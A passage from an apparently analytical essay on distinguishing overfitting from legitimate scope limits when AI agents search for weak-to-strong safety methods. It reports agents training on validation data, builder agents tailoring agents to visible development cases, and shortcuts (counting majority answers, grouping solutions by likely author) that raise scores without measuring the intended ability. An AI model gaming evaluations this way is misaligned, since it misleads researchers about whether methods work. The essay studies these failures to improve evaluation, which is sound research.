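There is also a mathematical reason to trust a method with a short description. Take one particular prompt, written before anyone saw the validation set. The model that the reproducer builds from it does not depend on that set, so its validation error is an honest estimate. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of validation examples. If M is the set of all prompts the compressor could have written, the chance that any of them leads to such an error is at most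 |M| times as large, where |M| is the number of prompts in M. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the description-length bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt in M satisfies

|validation error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2|M|/δ) / 2n )

The bound depends on the number of possible prompts only through its logarithm. With 150 possible prompts and δ = 0.05, the two errors differ by at most about 3 percentage points given 5,000 validation examples, and by at most about 15 given 200.

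The bound is much weaker for actual 32-token prompts because so many are possible. Assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a difference of almost 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, because it treats random strings of tokens as being as likely as sensible recipes. It also covers only the reproducer's model. The close match between the two models suggests that the explorer's own gain is real, but the bound doesn't establish this.

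### Inducing overfitting on purpose

A test for overfitting should detect overfitting when it is present, so Bertran and colleagues ran searches in which agents could read the validation data and were told to maximize the validation score. For some datasets they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels that an agent could raise its score by memorizing. The agents soon began training on the validation data.

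The researchers counted a checkpoint as overfitted if its validation score was more than 10% better than its holdout score, which was true of 38 of the 102 checkpoints. They then gave reproducers a 128-token prompt for each checkpoint and flagged the checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
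| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The test flagged every overfitted checkpoint (100% sensitivity) and passed 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity). A flag is weaker evidence when overfitting is rare. If 5% of the checkpoints had been overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of the flags would have been correct.

These explorers were also easy to detect, because they trained directly on validation examples and the reproducer had none to train on. An agent that gains a few points through hundreds of small decisions would be harder to detect, and the experiment does not show how well the test would do so. A model that had memorized the validation data before the experiment could also pass, because the reproducer would have memorized the same data.

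Anthropic's two teams measured a related property, the complexity of their agents' methods. Wen and colleagues worried that agents would accumulate tricks that fit only one dataset, so they counted lines of code and had Claude rate each method's complexity. Complexity rose along with PGR early in the search, then stayed nearly flat while PGR kept rising. In the August study, complexity rose throughout, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complex ones did not consistently score higher. These results are mildly encouraging, but lines of code are a poor measure of how much a method depends on the test set, and having a fresh agent rebuild the method would be more informative.

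### Feedback of one bit

The same reasoning suggests preventing overfitting by giving the explorer less information. Bertran and colleagues repeated their searches with a scoring system that returned only a single bit per model, indicating whether it had beaten the best one so far. They call this a ladder mechanism, after an earlier system for running fair competition leaderboards.

On all eight datasets, the explorers did at least as well on holdout data with one-bit feedback as with full scores. Most of the useful changes were apparently large enough to recognize from a yes or no.

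One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models, because the sequence of replies contains everything the explorer learned about the validation set. The researchers allowed at most 50 submissions and stopped a run after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the number of possible histories leading to the j-th improvement is the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. For the seventh, this is about 14 million. The description-length bound applies with the number of histories in place of |M|, and with δ divided by seven so that the guarantee holds for all seven improvements at once. For 5,000 validation examples, the bound limits the error to 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

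A sharper calculation for classification tasks narrowed the range to 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the stage of the search. The actual differences between validation and holdout scores were 0 to 1.9 points, within the limits on all five classification datasets.

The caps on submissions and improvements are necessary because without them an agent could still change one answer at a time and learn a label from each yes-or-no response. The researchers must also set the caps before the search starts. The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the validation set. With 200 examples, the limit at the seventh improvement would be about 23 points, which is too large to be of much use.

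### Development gains that disappeared

Agents overfit badly in some ordinary-looking settings. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that build or improve other agents. In five of the 25 tasks, the coding agent received a working agent and had to raise its score on an existing benchmark, such as one for web research or office work. The coding agent could submit versions and get feedback on a set of development cases. The version that scored highest on those cases then went to a final test on other cases from the same benchmark.

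Five models attempted all five tasks, for 25 runs. On average, the chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the development cases and only 1.8 on the held-out ones. Because both sets came from the same pool, the gap between these gains is close to a direct measurement of search overfitting.

Each task had only about 22 development cases on average, so a gain of 13.1 points is roughly three more cases solved. Some of that could be luck. But when Wang and colleagues examined the runs, they found that builders had fitted their agents to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

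The clearest example comes from PinchBench, a benchmark of productivity tasks with 20 cases for development and 40 held out. Two builders, both DeepSeek models, wrote agents that looked for keywords in a task and then followed instructions tailored to one of the categories the builders had seen. Compared with the agent its builder started with, one gained 8.1 points on the development cases and lost 15.2 on the held-out ones. The other lost 15.1 points on the held-out cases despite gaining 59.4 on the development cases, which is far too large a gain to be luck, even with only 20 cases.

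Other results from *AgentSWE* show a larger drop but are weaker evidence of search overfitting. When builders had to create an agent from a written description, 11 runs ended with development scores of at least 90, but their agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. These cases deliberately covered requirements that the two development examples left out, so the drop reflects both overfitting and a change in what the test measures.

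The contrast with the compression experiments probably comes from how much the agents could see and how much data they had. In their ordinary searches, Bertran and colleagues hid the validation examples, used at least 5,000 of them (or millions of tokens in the language task), and gave the explorers a separate training set. The builders in *AgentSWE* could read their cases, had only about two dozen, and used the same ones to design the agent and choose the final version. Bertran's explorers also overfitted when they could read the validation examples.

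By this comparison, the April search was at greater risk of overfitting than the August search because it had unlimited access to exact scores, although the August benchmarks were small.

### Passing every test and failing elsewhere

All of these tests take their fresh data from the source that guided the search, so they can detect a method that fitted particular examples but not one that relies on a property of the whole source. The April method that failed on code because it lacked good unaided predictions would probably have passed. A fresh agent given a short description of it would get a similar score on chat, and that score would hold on new chat questions. A method that uses a shortcut that holds throughout the source would also pass, and Wen and colleagues found some shortcuts that held even on their out-of-distribution test sets.

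A test on fresh data from the same source can show how much of a method's failure on a distant task is due to overfitting. Suppose a method has a PGR of 0.80 on its development set, 0.75 on fresh data from the same source and −0.25 on a distant task. Overfitting accounts for only 0.05 of the 1.05 drop, and the remaining 1.00 needs another explanation. If the score on fresh data had been 0.10, overfitting would account for 0.70 of the drop, and the method would have had little gain even on data from its own source.

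## What makes a scope limit legitimate

Researchers can respond to almost any failure by saying that their method has a limited scope. This is useful only if they also name a condition, C, and claim that the method works wherever C holds. For the April method that failed on code, C might be that the strong model can judge most of the examples correctly before training.

Sociologists have long discussed scope conditions because few of their theories hold for every society or group. Wikitheoria, an online collection of sociological theory, defines a scope condition as a statement that sets up a "provisional domain" in which a theory's propositions apply. In their 1985 article *Scope Statements*, Henry Walker and Bernard Cohen argued that a theory can't be evaluated without such a statement. If a theory about committees fails in a study of army platoons, its critics will count this against it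 and its defenders will reply that platoons are a different kind of group. Neither side can settle this unless the theory came with a statement of which groups it covers.

For a claim about an AI method, C should meet three requirements:

- People can check whether C holds without running the method.
- C holds where the method succeeded and is missing where it failed.
- C correctly predicts the results of new cases, including some successes.

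The book chapter *Scope* introduces the idea with Hooke's law: a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, unless someone pulls too hard. "The law holds until the stretch stops being proportional to the force" is true but only repeats the law. "The law holds as long as the spring returns to its original length when released" is better, because anyone can check this without comparing stretch and force. This condition is nearly right for steel springs, but it also has to specify the material, because a rubber band springs back even though its stretch is not proportional to the force.

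### Checking C without running the method

The strong model's accuracy before training is an acceptable condition, because a researcher can measure it on a few hundred examples with known answers before anyone trains a student. "The task suits the method" is not acceptable, because a researcher can check it only by trying the method.

Even this condition is hard to check where it matters most, because weak-to-strong methods are for situations in which nobody has the correct answers. Researchers would need a test that doesn't require the answers, such as whether the model still picks the same reply when the two replies swap places. If its pick changes, its judgments of which reply is better aren't stable, but a model can also be consistently wrong, so consistency is only a proxy for accuracy. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the probabilities of the letters A and B were a proxy for the model's knowledge,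 and possibly a poor one.

Expectation states theory, a social psychology research program on how inequalities develop between group members, similarly limits its scope to groups whose members share a task and think they should consider one another's opinions. *On Scope Conditions* (Foschi, 1997) examines how an experiment can meet such conditions and how the experimenter can check that it did. For example, an experimenter might pay the group for a correct joint answer and later ask the members whether they had felt obliged to listen to each other. Neither step depends on whether one member dominated the discussion. In computer security, the scope condition is the threat model, which states what an attacker knows and can do.

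A method can work even if its assumptions are false, so we can't simply take C from those assumptions. The EM posterior method assumes that the chance of a teacher error follows a simple formula with four inputs, including the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. Real teachers surely don't follow the formula exactly, but it only has to be close enough for the corrected labels to be better than the originals. *In defense of unrealistic assumptions*, an essay on sociological theory, suggests that people who demand realistic assumptions are probably confusing assumptions with scope conditions.

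### Accounting for successes as well as failures

Taken literally, "the method works wherever C holds" is false only if the method fails somewhere that C holds. A success where C is missing would not contradict the claim, but it would show that the method can work without C, which makes the absence of C a poor explanation for the failures.

The method worked on math solutions, so if those were just as long as the computer programs, length cannot explain the April failure. The strong model's accuracy before training fits the results better, because its unaided predictions were much stronger on math. Checks like this require people to state both where a method should work and where it should fail. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for scientific research that uses machine learning, includes an item for contexts in which authors do not expect their findings to hold.

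Some failures should not count as support for C. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise researchers who want to explain revolutions to include countries without one only if a revolution was possible there. Similarly, if a weak teacher is already as good as a fully supervised student, there is no gap for a method to recover. A method tested in ten such settings would fail in all ten. Any condition that happened to be missing from all ten would appear to explain the failures, although every other method would have failed there too.

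### Getting new cases right

A condition can match a handful of results by luck. The unnamed April method presumably worked on chat, since the team chose it for its results there, then worked on math and failed on code. A condition that held at random, with even odds in each setting, would match this pattern one time in eight. Someone who considered 40 such conditions would find about five that fit. After five more settings, the expected number that still fit would be about 0.16.

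The conditions that could explain a method's failure overlap in practice, so the number of new test settings matters less than whether they separate the rival explanations. If the method needs a strong model with good unaided predictions, it should succeed on a coding dataset where those predictions are good and fail on a math dataset where they are bad. If its problem is with code, it should fail on the coding dataset and succeed on the math one.

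Thomann and Oana, in *Scope Statements in Empirical Social Research*, recommend a similar exercise for the social sciences, where most results depend on context but researchers rarely state their scope. They propose using counterfactual reasoning to assess a scope statement and widen it where possible. Machine-learning researchers can often run the alternative cases that political scientists often have to imagine.

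Some social scientists would object that testing can never turn an observed pattern into a scope condition. *Various Thoughts and Links*, a blog post on methods in political science, agrees with the political scientist Dimiter Toshkov that scope conditions should come only from a theory. On this view, if a theory implies that its conclusion requires X, a researcher has a logical reason to leave out cases without X. A limit found by looking at the data is only a "selection criterion", a choice that is neither true nor false.

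This objection is too strict for method searches, which often produce methods that nobody has a theory of. If someone notices a condition in the data and it then predicts the next ten results, it has done what people mainly want from a theory. But the objection is right until those results arrive, because the condition is still a guess, and psychology's replication debate has shown how easily people invent one after a failure. A condition that follows from how the method works starts out more credible, but it still has to predict correctly.

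### The argument that overfitting is only narrow scope

A skeptic could argue that none of this separates a scope limit from overfitting:

1. Every method works on some set of cases.
2. An overfitted method works on its development set.
3. A method's scope is the set of cases on which it works.
4. Therefore an overfitted method has a scope, namely its development set, and overfitting is only the narrowest possible scope limit.

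If the argument is sound, "limited scope" is just a kinder name for overfitting, and researchers will use it for their own methods.

Almost every method works on some set of cases, so we learn very little about a method from knowing that such a set exists. A lie detector that flips a coin works on the roughly half of all statements it gets right, but nobody can identify those statements without flipping the coin.

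An overfitted method may not work even on its development set. If it won because of a lucky random seed, running it again on the same set will give an ordinary score. If it won because the questions happened to suit it, a second run will score just as well, so the method does work there, but it is of little use on those questions because their answers are already known.

The main mistake is to define a method's scope by just listing the cases where it works. Suppose a search for a method overfits to 200 questions, so the method does well on those but badly on 200 new questions from the same source. The two sets differ only by chance in topics, authors and difficulty, so no general property of the questions explains the result, and the only way to state the method's scope is to say "the original 200 questions".

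This condition does surprisingly well on the three requirements. Anyone can check it against a list, it separates the successes from the failures, and it correctly predicts that the method will fail on every new question. But it can never predict a new success, because a new question cannot be one of the original 200. C must therefore predict some successes on new questions as well as failures. People want to know a method's scope so that they can decide where to use it next, and an overfitted method does not work on anything new.

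A narrow scope can be legitimate. Siponen, Klaavuniemi and Xiao (2023) argue in *Splitting versus lumping* that sciences often progress by dividing a broad model into several narrower, more accurate ones. Psychologists stopped treating memory as a single faculty when they found that different kinds had different mechanisms. In an article on research traditions, Mahoney and Goertz observe that qualitative researchers narrow their scope to avoid mixing cases with different causes. A narrow scope can also be useful. Nobody expects one flu vaccine to work against every type of influenza, but a vaccine for one strain is still useful because people will keep catching that strain.

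The skeptic is right that whether a failure counts as overfitting or a scope limit depends on the choice of source. The Kaggle competition, for example, had brain recordings from only seven people. A classifier might learn the peculiarities of those seven, pass a test on fresh recordings from them, and fail on everyone else. This is a harmless scope limit if the aim is to build a device for those seven people, but if they are meant to represent the whole population, the classifier has overfitted to a sample of seven.

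Researchers often leave this choice open. According to *The worst of both worlds* (2022), a comparison of errors in psychology and machine learning, claims in both fields are often impossible to refute, partly because nobody has defined the population they are about. Attempts to collect a new sample from the implied population are rare, and in some of them the original claims no longer held. Researchers who have not defined a population cannot say what would count as a new sample from it, so the skeptic's objection does apply to them.

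The skeptic is also right that a method can both overfit and have limited scope. In the earlier example of a 30-point gain, 8 points came from overfitting and 22 were real for that source, but those 22 may not carry over to other sources.

### A shortcut that held on the distant test

The shortcut that agents found in the April study's math data is a harder case. With it, a program could grade proposed solutions by accepting the most common answer.

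Counting works because correct solutions have the same answer, while wrong ones often have different answers. If four of ten solutions to a problem are correct and the six wrong ones all have different answers, the most frequent answer is the correct one, and counting grades all ten solutions correctly. If five of the wrong solutions make the same mistake, counting accepts those five, rejects the four correct ones, and grades only one of the ten correctly.

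Wen and colleagues had a test that might have exposed such a shortcut. The math problems used for training came from DAPO-Math-17K, and the out-of-distribution ones came from AIME, an American high-school competition. High-scoring ideas that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the out-of-distribution tests for both math and coding. The test problems were different, but judging by these results, they still contained the patterns that the shortcuts relied on.

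The pattern would appear in a fresh draw from DAPO-Math-17K, and it did appear in AIME. This is not search overfitting, because the pattern does not come from chance features of particular questions.

The counting shortcut does look like a method with a scope limit. Condition C would be that each problem comes with several solutions, their answers can be compared, and wrong solutions rarely agree. Someone could check this on a small graded sample without running the shortcut on the rest. The condition fits the two successes and predicts that counting would work on physics problems with numerical answers and fail if each problem came with only one solution. If those predictions are right, the shortcut's scope is legitimate and quite wide.

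But the study was about whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, and counting answers uses neither model, so the fault is in the measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains the difference using the idea of validity from psychological testing. Under suitable conditions, a benchmark score estimates a model's expected error on the problem the test data came from, but any broader conclusion needs further support. In the April study, a high PGR from counting answers is good evidence that the program can grade solutions to problems like these, but no evidence that it would help people supervise a model more capable than themselves.

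Whether the shortcut is a good method therefore depends on the claim. It is reasonable to claim that it grades math solutions efficiently, with the scope limit that there must be many attempts at each problem. The claim that it can supervise stronger models is false even on the development set, where its score is high. A claim can meet the three requirements and still have this problem, because they cover whether someone has correctly described where a score will be high, not whether the score measures the right thing.

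An even clearer example comes from the coding data, where some agents wrote tests for the proposed programs and ran them. Running a program is an excellent way to find out whether it works, and it has a much wider scope than most of the methods in the study, but it provides no information about learning from a weak teacher.

A direct check would be to replace the teacher's labels with random ones. A method that learns from the teacher should then get much worse, while a method that counts answers or runs programs would score the same.

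### A quirk of one model family

Suppose a method makes one company's models less sycophantic because those models become more cautious whenever a certain phrase appears in their instructions. The method works on models of every size in the family and on new questions, but fails on other companies' models.

As with the seven people, whether this is overfitting depends on the population the models are drawn from. A team that uses only this family may reasonably treat it as the whole population, but a team that wants a method for language models in general has in effect sampled only one family.

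"The model belongs to this family" meets all three requirements as long as new models in the family keep the quirk. But the family name is only a proxy for the quirk, which the company could remove in its next training run. "The model becomes more cautious when it reads this phrase" is a better condition because anyone can check it on any model in a few minutes. It also leads to different predictions from the family name, since the method should work on another company's model with the same quirk and fail on a future member of the family that has lost it.

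The coding data in the April study contain a real example of something similar. The team collected solutions from several models so that agents couldn't exploit the writing style of a single one. This precaution created a new shortcut, which an agent learned to use by grouping the solutions by the model that had probably written them and identifying which groups contained more correct answers. The shortcut depends on the models differing in both style and skill, and it would presumably fail if every solution came from the same model.

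A scope limit based on model size can also be a proxy for a more useful one based on ability. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. They also warn that an idea discovered on a large model might fail on a small one if it relies on what the model can do without training. Researchers can measure the ability needed in each case, and a good small model may have it when a poor large one does not.

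### When no single classifier could work

Sometimes a method fails in a new setting because nothing of its kind could have worked in both the old setting and the new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, make this precise for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for the correct labels. The classifier h learns from a source domain and is then used in a target domain. H is the set of classifiers under consideration. For every h in H,

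target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong in the source domain.

The divergence, d, measures how differently the classifiers in H can behave in the two domains. Any two classifiers disagree at some rate in each domain, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair in H. If two spam filters disagree about 2% of one person's email and 30% of another's, the difference for that pair is 28 percentage points. The divergence matters because you can't tell from source data which of two classifiers is better if they disagree only in the target.

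λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. Call the classifier that achieves it h*.

The proof compares h with h*. In the target domain, h can be wrong only if h* is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree in the target at most ½d more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, the sum of the errors of h* in both domains. If d is estimated from a finite sample, the bound has another term for sampling error.

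A spam filter example shows why d and λ are separate. Suppose two people receive the same mix of email, half of it newsletters. One considers every newsletter spam and the other wants them all, but they agree about everything else. The inputs are identical, so d is 0. But any filter must be wrong about each newsletter for one of the two people, so λ is 0.5. A filter that is perfect for one person is wrong about half of the other's email.

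Now suppose two people agree completely about what spam is, but one receives email in English and the other in Portuguese. Some filter could work for both, so λ is close to 0. But two filters that agree on all the English email may disagree on most of the Portuguese, so d may be large. A filter trained only on English email may fail on Portuguese email, even though a better one exists.

When λ is large, no classifier can do well in both domains, because λ is by definition the lowest total error a classifier can have across the two. The target error of h is therefore at least λ minus its source error. If λ is 0.5 and the source error is 0.05, the target error is at least 0.45. A large value on the right-hand side of the bound does not prove that a classifier will fail, because the bound is only an upper limit.

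Researchers can check only part of this in advance. They can estimate d without labels, and they can get a closely related measure by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The better the classifier does, the further apart the domains are. Estimating λ requires labels from both domains. A small d is not enough, because the emails themselves would not reveal that people disagree about newsletters.

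λ also depends on what the classifiers can see. If every email included the recipient's name, one filter could learn both people's preferences, and λ would fall to 0. A large λ is therefore a limit on a particular set of classifiers with particular inputs.

When λ is large, no classifier in H works well in both domains, so a better search within H would not have found one. If λ is small and the classifier still fails in the target domain, H contained a better one. The search may have overfitted, or it may have found a shortcut that holds only in the source domain. The bound does not distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could detect overfitting by measuring the source error on fresh data.

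The bound also applies only to a classifier that stays fixed across domains. Most methods in the April and August studies produce a new model for each setting, so a large λ between chat and code would not have ruled out success. For example, a method that trains a filter on each person's own labels serves both newsletter readers well, even though no single filter can.

A small λ also does not mean that a method will transfer. A classifier that does well on both chat replies and computer programs probably exists, since a very capable model could presumably judge both. But its existence did not help the April method, which needed good unaided predictions from a particular 4-billion-parameter model.

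Ben-David and colleagues mention other bounds, for learning several tasks together, that can be useful even when the tasks' best classifiers are quite different, but those bounds require labeled data from every task. One could also restate their own inequality for methods instead of classifiers, and the same proof would work. But estimating d would then require running many methods on both tasks and comparing the resulting classifiers, and anyone who had done that would already know which methods worked.

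## Failures that show neither overfitting nor a scope limit

A method can fail a distant test even though it didn't overfit and the new setting meets all its preconditions. Someone may have set up the method badly, or the test may have left no room for an improvement to show. The test may also have included too few questions or models to detect an improvement, or measured the wrong thing. Researchers can check for all of these problems, usually with much less effort than another search would take.

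### Faulty transfer

Faulty transfer occurs when a method fails in a new setting because the user adapted it badly, though it would have worked if adapted carefully. For example, a learning rate that suits a model with 2 billion parameters may ruin a larger one, and a prompt written for one model family may work poorly on another.

The meaning of a result depends on how much adaptation the researchers allowed.

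| Adaptation allowed | If the method succeeds | If the method fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | It works as published, with no tuning in the new setting | The settings may be wrong, and the idea may still work |
| Retuning settings | The idea carries over, for users who are able to tune it | Wrong settings are a less likely cause, if the tuning covered a wide range |
| Changing components | Some relative of the method works there | The broader idea is in doubt, though another variant might work |

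Wen and colleagues chose the middle level for math and code, so a poor learning rate is less likely to explain the method's failure on code. But retuning by picking the setting that scores best on the distant test inflates the result, so the tuning needs its own data. In weak-to-strong training, tuning against correct labels also uses information that a real user wouldn't have. And a team that keeps changing components until something works has started a new search, with the distant task as its development set.

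Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a setting. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the suspected fault was the way the team asked for the model's preferences, which could count as a setting or a component.

The distinction is much clearer in *UNSATZ*, a benchmark by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) in which AI agents study simulated systems, such as two populations that compete for hidden resources. An agent runs experiments within a fixed budget and writes a program containing its proposed equations for the system. The benchmark's software then fits the coefficients. The program passes if it predicts the results of experiments the agent never saw, including ones with unusual starting conditions, interventions or much longer runs. The equations are like a method's components, and the coefficients are like its settings.

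A program with good equations could fail because the software found bad coefficients. The software normally searches from six starting points, with at most 60 evaluations each. Ji and colleagues refitted 248 failed programs from 24 starting points with 200 evaluations each, a budget about 13 times as large, and none passed.

This is good evidence against bad coefficients only if refitting would have found good ones, which it doesn't always do. The researchers also fitted the true equations to the data that agents had bought in 490 failed investigations. The true equations passed in 268 cases when the fitting started from random points, and in another 180 only when it started from the true coefficients. An agent with the right equations could therefore have failed in those 180 cases. In the other 42, the data did not determine the coefficients.

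Swapping data between agents gave stronger evidence. On systems that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data. The failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's data. Most of the agents' failures on these systems were therefore due to their equations.

In one of the benchmark's spectroscopy tasks, three agents made a small setup error. They left out the lines that connected the experimental settings to their equations, so their predictions didn't change with the settings. Claude tested the connection on a minimal example, found the mistake and passed easily. Kimi blamed the fitting software and DeepSeek substituted its own formula, and both submitted constants. After moving a safety method to a new codebase, researchers can make a similar check by running the new code on the original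 model and data. If it doesn't reproduce the original score, the new code probably has a bug.

### No room to measure

Suppose a model already behaves safely on 95% of 200 test questions. If a method makes it fail four more, its score falls from 0.95 to 0.93. Headroom closed, the change in score divided by the gap to a perfect score, is then −0.02/0.05, or −40%. The same four questions would give −4% for a model that started at 0.50. A far holdout can easily exaggerate a small drop in this way, because researchers often choose a larger model for it and larger models may start with higher scores. Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks need to be selected afresh for each model for this reason.

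Even a model scoring just under the upper limit of 0.9 has little room to improve. A score of 0.9 on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, which is 21% of the 10 points left to gain.

The lower limit of 0.05 screens out models that may lack a necessary ability, but a missing ability can also make a model look safe. A model that can't use tools will never carry out an attacker's instruction to send an email, so it may get a nearly perfect score for resisting prompt injection, which leaves a method little room to improve it.

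The size of PGR's error at small gaps is easy to estimate. If G is the gap between the weak teacher and the fully supervised student, and all three accuracies in the formula have independent errors with standard deviation σ, then approximately

standard error of PGR = (σ / G) × √(1 + (1 − PGR)² + PGR²)

With about 500 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error σ of around 2 points. For a method with a true PGR of 0.5, the standard error of the PGR is 0.12 if the gap is 20 points, 0.24 if it is 10 and about 0.5 if it is 5. With the 5-point gap, this method would get a PGR of −0.25 or worse roughly one time in ten even though it works, while with the 20-point gap this would almost never happen. The three models usually answer the same questions, so some of their errors cancel, but a small gap still makes the PGR unreliable. Readers can spot the problem if researchers publish the three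 accuracies alongside the PGR.

The best way to check whether a test has room to show an improvement is to see whether any other method raises the score. In the April study, the top method recovered 0.47 of the gap on code, so the other method's failure there can't be a floor or ceiling effect. If a method fails because the model lacks some ability, while other methods succeed in the same setting, that ability is a precondition of the method and the failure shows a real scope limit. But if every method fails, including training on the correct answers, the test provides almost no evidence about any of them.

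### Too few questions or too few models

Suppose a method raises a model's score by 15 points on the near holdout. On a far holdout of 40 questions, the untrained model gets 20 right and the trained model gets 18, so the method seems to have lowered the score by 5 points.

If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.11

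The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −27 to +17 points. It includes the full 15-point gain, so the test does not show that the method lost any of that gain. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the interval would be about −9 to −1, and the failure would be clear.

Comparing the models question by question can narrow the interval. Suppose they disagree on only ten of the 40 questions, with the trained model right on four and the untrained one on six. The standard error then falls to about 8 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly −20 to +10 points. The method has probably lost some of its gain in that case, but we still don't know whether it helps or harms.

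Chen and colleagues required at least 25 scorable samples per benchmark to tell a real gain from noise. They counted underlying scenarios rather than questions, because 200 questions reworded from 25 scenarios aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence. Still, 25 is a low minimum. A score of 50% on 25 samples has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so only a very large change would stand out. At their average of about 200 samples, the margin is about 7 points.

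If the claim is about models in general and the test has only one new model, as in *cua-speedrun*, adding test questions won't help. A failure on one model is compatible with success on 0 to 79% of similar models, according to the 95% Wilson interval. If the method fails on five models out of five, the upper limit is still 43%.

Small samples can also hide real transfer. In another part of *UNSATZ*, an agent studied one system, and then fresh copies of the agent studied a second system that shared a mechanism with the first. Copies that started with nothing solved the second system in 4 of 35 cases (a Wilson interval of 5% to 26%). Copies that received the program from the first investigation solved it in 6 of 35 (8% to 33%). From these figures, the program seems to help little.

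But only six of the 35 programs had solved the first system. Copies that received one of those six solved the related system five times, while copies that started with nothing solved it twice. Ji and colleagues also gave some copies the true program for the first system. Altogether, copies with a correct program solved the related system in 15 of 42 cases, and copies without one solved it in 5 of 64. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). On a control system without the shared mechanism, a correct program made no clear difference.

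### Employment tests and validity generalization

Employers use tests to predict how well applicants will do a job. A test's validity is the correlation between its scores and later job performance. From the 1920s to the 1970s, the same test would have high validity in one company and almost none in another, even for apparently identical jobs. This variation may have been mostly noise, but psychologists usually explained it by situational specificity, the theory that validity depends on subtle differences between workplaces. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) recount in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* that supporters of the theory thought these differences were difficult or impossible to detect by studying the jobs. In effect, they were claiming a scope limit without being able to say what condition set it, and employers had to pay for a new validation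 study in every workplace.

Starting in 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of the variation came from sampling error and other flaws in the studies, which they called artifacts. For example, supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable, and companies can only rate the people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. Both problems lower the observed correlation between test scores and performance, by different amounts in different studies.

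Sampling error alone can be large. The standard error of a correlation r in a study of N people is approximately

(1 − r²) / √(N − 1)

If the true correlation is 0.20 and a company tests 30 employees, the standard error is 0.18, so the observed correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.55. Even with about 100 employees per study, only about half of studies would find a statistically significant result, so researchers could conclude that the test works in some places and not others even if it works equally well everywhere.

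DeGeest and Schmidt describe 16 studies of one clerical test, with samples of 30 to 323 people. The validities ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant. Sampling error accounted for 98% of the variation. After corrections, the estimated average validity was 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

One of the best tests of Schmidt and Hunter's approach, validity generalization, came from repeated studies in a single workplace. If differences between workplaces caused the variation in results, these studies should have agreed. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993) explain in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* that their results varied about as much as those of studies from different workplaces.

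AI researchers can use this test by drawing many samples of 40 questions from the near holdout and counting how often the method fails on a sample. If the method raises accuracy from 50% to 65% and the models' errors are independent, about one sample in ten will show no gain. A single failure to show a gain on a far holdout of 40 questions is therefore weak evidence of a scope limit.

Later researchers found that validity generalization had attributed too much of the variation between studies to artifacts. The 1993 analysis attributed 82% of the variation in its validities to artifacts, up from 70% under older procedures, and suggested that uncorrected artifacts might explain the rest. But a 2003 review by Cortina put the typical share at only 21.7%. Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017), in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, examined 741 sets of pooled results from seven areas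 of workplace psychology. Dividing the studies into more specific groups reduced the unexplained variation by an average of 73.1%, which suggests that much of it reflected real differences between the studies. But each group had fewer studies, so its average was less certain.

Critics also objected that even if artifacts can explain the variation in a test's results, it doesn't follow that the test works equally well everywhere. Real differences between workplaces may be correlated with differences in the artifacts, so correcting for the artifacts can also remove some of the real differences. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier work had overcorrected for the similarity of the people hired. They still found employment tests useful, but considerably less valid than psychologists had thought.

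In *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization* (2017), Schmidt and his allies replied to Tett's team that validity generalization means most or all of the validities in the distribution should be positive and useful, not that they should be equal. They describe the low end of the distribution by subtracting 1.28 standard deviations from the average, which leaves about 90% of settings above it. For an average of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the low end is 0.13, so the test would have some value in most workplaces and work much better in some than in others.

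This weaker claim is easier to defend. DeSimone and Fezzey, in *Is it also time to revisit situational specificity?*, call the strongest form of validity generalization "indefensible", but accept that a test's validity can generalize in direction but not in size. The same may be true of many safety methods. If the measurements are precise enough, a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code is a real difference in size, but the method helps on both.

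### A broken distant test

A metric, judge or set of labels can measure what it is meant to in one setting and something else in another. Chen and colleagues used grade-school math problems to check that their methods hadn't damaged the models' general abilities. They let the models write out their working, because small models' accuracy collapses when they give only the final answer. A test without working might suit a large model but could not detect a real decline in a small one.

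Their grader reads the last number in the response. Suppose a method for reducing overconfidence taught a model to finish with "I am 90% sure". The grader would take 90 as the answer and mark correct solutions wrong, so the score would drop sharply even though the model's math was as good as before. Someone who read 20 responses would see the cause.

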